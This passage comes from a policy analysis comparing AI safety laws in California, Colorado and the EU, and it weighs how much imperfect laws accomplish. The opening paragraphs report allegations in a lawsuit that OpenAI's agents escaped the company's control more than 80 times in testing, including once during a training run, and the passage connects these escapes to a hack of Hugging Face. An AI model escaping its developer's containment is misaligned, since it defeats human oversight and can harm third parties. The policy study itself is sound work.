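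According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to state investigators that its agents had escaped its control more than 80 times in tests. The company had made 27 of these incidents public by the time Bonta sued, International Business Times UK reports. The complaint also describes an agent that escaped during a training run on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. OpenAI detected the escape within minutes, but staff did not stop the run for two more hours. No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit singled out his company for a problem every major lab had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

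Bonta wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities he named, the penalties would total $400,000. A law with SB 53's maximum penalty and a broader definition of an incident could have cost OpenAI up to $80 million for failing to report those 80 incidents. The court might count violations differently. Bonta also wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and those orders could matter far more than the penalties.

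The lawsuit shows that a state without a frontier safety law still has some power over a dangerous developer, so B should include only what such a law adds to ordinary liability. A reporting law could help the state act sooner. California learned of the 80 incidents by investigating a company that was already in the news, and Bonta went to court four months after the attack. If developers had been required to report every escape from a test environment, the state could have learned about the problem before Hugging Face became a victim.

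### How SB 53 affected the next law

SB 53 does better if its purpose was to prepare for a stronger law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, presents it that way and calls it "a critical first step". On this view, SB 53 eases the evidence dilemma by producing information that later laws can use. The report also says California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, improve its system for evaluating models, and prepare for recursive self-improvement.

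Some contributors to the report were not neutral. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar also co-led the group that first proposed this approach to Newsom, and has since joined Anthropic. Another writer went to the Office of Emergency Services. Dean Ball, who opposed SB 1047 and advised on the report, now works for OpenAI. But the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank skeptical of regulation, reached a similar view. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

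That is a reasonable case for starting with transparency, but SB 53 has so far produced little evidence about the incidents that alarmed legislators most. By the end of August 2026, California had learned more about loss of control from Hugging Face's security team and a few outside investigators than from its own reporting system.

SB 53's failure did make the next step clearer. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law it had lobbied against (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). This suggests that SB 53 had not been very costly to obey, although OpenAI was under investigation and had other reasons to sound cooperative. In September Newsom ordered officials to recommend changes and told agencies to speed up work on two new laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state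 register of AI auditors.

The recommendations, published on 18 November, would let the state order an immediate shutdown of a dangerous model and limit the use of AI to design more AI, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical incidents. The state would license auditors and might assign them to companies. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that a METR staff member told a state hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs.

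The attack on Hugging Face would have pushed California to act even without SB 53, so the apparent progression from a weak law to a stronger one is not enough to show that D is negative. SB 53 did contribute an office that receives reports, a definition that legislators could widen, and a hearing at which an official had to say publicly that the country's most notorious AI incident did not count.

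Some of the complacency that Marcus had feared also appeared. When Mission Local asked about the veto in early September, Newsom's spokeswoman said the question ignored that he had signed SB 53. Newsom issued his order nine days later, so the complacency was brief, but it took a major hack and a public panic to end it.

The weak state laws may also hinder stronger ones outside California. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examines an OpenAI plan to write the main rules of the three state laws into federal law and then stop states from going further. California's stronger rules are not yet law. Legislators could not introduce bills until 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, takes office in January.

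### Colorado's repair

Colorado's SB 24-205 is a good test of the promise to pass a flawed law and fix it later, because the governor made that promise on the day he signed it. The law was about discrimination, so its history is not evidence about preventing a catastrophe.

Under Colorado's law, a business using AI to choose between job applicants would have had to run a risk-management programme and assess the system's effects. Governor Polis signed the law in May 2024, and EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) mentions his "reservations".

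Fixing the law took almost exactly two years. Attempts to amend it failed in the 2025 session, so legislators delayed its start from February to 30 June 2026. In April 2026 xAI sued to block the law. The US Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, arguing that provisions meant to promote diversity violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. LawFuel calls this the first federal attempt to strike down a state AI law. On 27 April a magistrate judge suspended enforcement at the request of both sides. The legislature then passed a replacement by 57 votes to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate, and Polis signed it on 14 May.

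The 2024 law therefore never took effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Its replacement, SB 26-189, applies from 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned in May that xAI's lawsuit could delay that date.

| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | AI that is a "substantial factor" in an important decision | Automated tools that "materially influence" one |
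| Risk management | Programmes and impact assessments | None |
| Detailed rules from the state | Optional | Required |
| Who pays for harm | Any liable company could owe the full amount | Each pays according to its fault |

The comparison comes from Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. The new law is weaker in most respects, but it requires the state to write detailed rules and gives consumers rights to information when software influences a decision about them.

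Polis kept his promise, and Colorado's experience gives some support to Herbert Lin's view that a law on the books gets people to negotiate. A bipartisan committee recommended the changes, and the new version passed almost unanimously a year after attempts to amend the law had failed. An approaching deadline probably helped. Without the 2024 law, Colorado might have had no law of this kind.

But neither version will protect anyone until at least January 2027, about 31 months after Polis signed the first one. A notice in 2027 does not help a job applicant whom an unfair program rejected in 2025. Businesses meanwhile had to decide whether to prepare for duties that might disappear. The first law's B was therefore zero, and its C was above zero for any company that took it seriously.

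The risk of being stuck with a flawed law was small in Colorado, since the state changed its mind quickly, though easy repeal also helps companies that want a weaker law. The federal government and xAI could also challenge the law in court, which required no legislative majority. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the repeal to growing worries about overregulation, citing Trump's campaign against state laws and a European agreement that same month to delay the EU AI Act.

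### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is much broader than the American laws. It bans a few practices, sets strict duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and medical devices, and regulates general-purpose models separately. It entered into force in August 2024, but the bans applied only from February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models from August 2025. Most high-risk duties were due in August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products a year later.

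The high-risk rules depended on technical standards that did not yet exist. For example, the Act requires a company that makes hiring software to use suitable data and allow for human oversight, but the standards were supposed to explain how. The standards bodies missed their deadlines. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws, and negotiators agreed on the AI changes in May 2026.

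These changes entered into force on 27 July, six days before the main high-risk duties were due to start. They delayed those duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the duties for regulated products by a year, to August 2028. They also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026, as the National Law Review reported.

The EU corrected its mistake in about eight months, which is fast for a body that needs agreement between its Parliament and member governments. But by then, careful companies had already done much of the work to comply. Suppose one firm spends €2 million preparing for August 2026 and can reuse three quarters of that work later. It loses €500,000, while a rival that waited, expecting a postponement, loses nothing. Colorado repealed its law about six weeks before the deadline, which also favored companies that had waited.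 If companies learn to expect last-minute delays, fewer will prepare for the next deadline, and a law's protection will start later than its official date.

The rules for general-purpose models began on time. Developers have to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the largest models must also test for serious risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These rules needed standards too, but the Commission arranged for a voluntary code of practice that companies could sign to show compliance. The code appeared in July 2025, a few weeks before the duties began. Most leading American developers signed it, though Meta refused.

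The AI Office did not gain its main powers to enforce these duties until the summer of 2026, so for a year companies had obligations but risked little by ignoring them. But the delay gave them time to write documents and build procedures before they could be fined.

The code also covers a broader range of incidents than SB 53. It gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving one of their largest models, even if no one was hurt. OpenAI signed the code, but the Act regulates models that companies place on the European market. OpenAI says an unreleased research model played the main part in the July attack, so the company could argue that the reporting duty didn't apply. The AI Kill Switch Act in the US Congress would have had a similar gap.

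The European case supports phasing in a law. A legislature that is unsure about one section can give it a later date and let the others take effect, as the EU eventually did. A sunrise clause that started the section only once the standards were ready would have avoided the need to postpone it later.

### How little four cases prove

| Case | Harm averted (B) | Costs (C) | Flexibility (I) | Effect on a better law (D) |
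|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | None; if signed, perhaps earlier audits and reports | Avoided | Waiting produced an expert report, which SB 53 followed only in part | A weaker law a year later; the governor revived some vetoed ideas after two |
| SB 53 and its successors | Unknown; no report required for the Hugging Face attack | Probably low | High: California was planning changes within a year | Probably helpful in California; less clear in Congress |
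| Colorado, SB 24-205 | None; never took effect | Preparation for duties that disappeared | High: replaced after two years | A narrower law, which might not exist otherwise |
| EU AI Act | Unknown; high-risk duties delayed | Preparation for dates that moved | Fairly high: postponed in eight months | New bans, but later high-risk duties |

The table provides the most evidence about C, I and D, and very little about B, which matters most in the case for laws against catastrophe. No AI catastrophe happened in places with or without these laws. Nobody could tell from one year's events whether a law had cut a 2% yearly hazard by a tenth.

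The cases are also not independent. Wiener wrote both California bills and Newsom decided on both. New York and Illinois copied California, and the delay in Europe added to the pressure on Colorado. One hack in July 2026 did more to change American opinion than any of these laws. Even if the four had been independent and had all pointed the same way, chance alone would produce that result one time in eight if weak laws were as likely to hinder stronger ones as to help them.

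The four laws are also famous cases, and people remember SB 1047 partly because it had a successor. A state bill that died in committee and never had one would be better evidence about the harm from waiting, but hardly anyone writes about those bills. Most of these laws are also very new. Colorado's replacement law and New York's RAISE Act both take effect on 1 January 2027, the same day California's first summary of incident reports is due.
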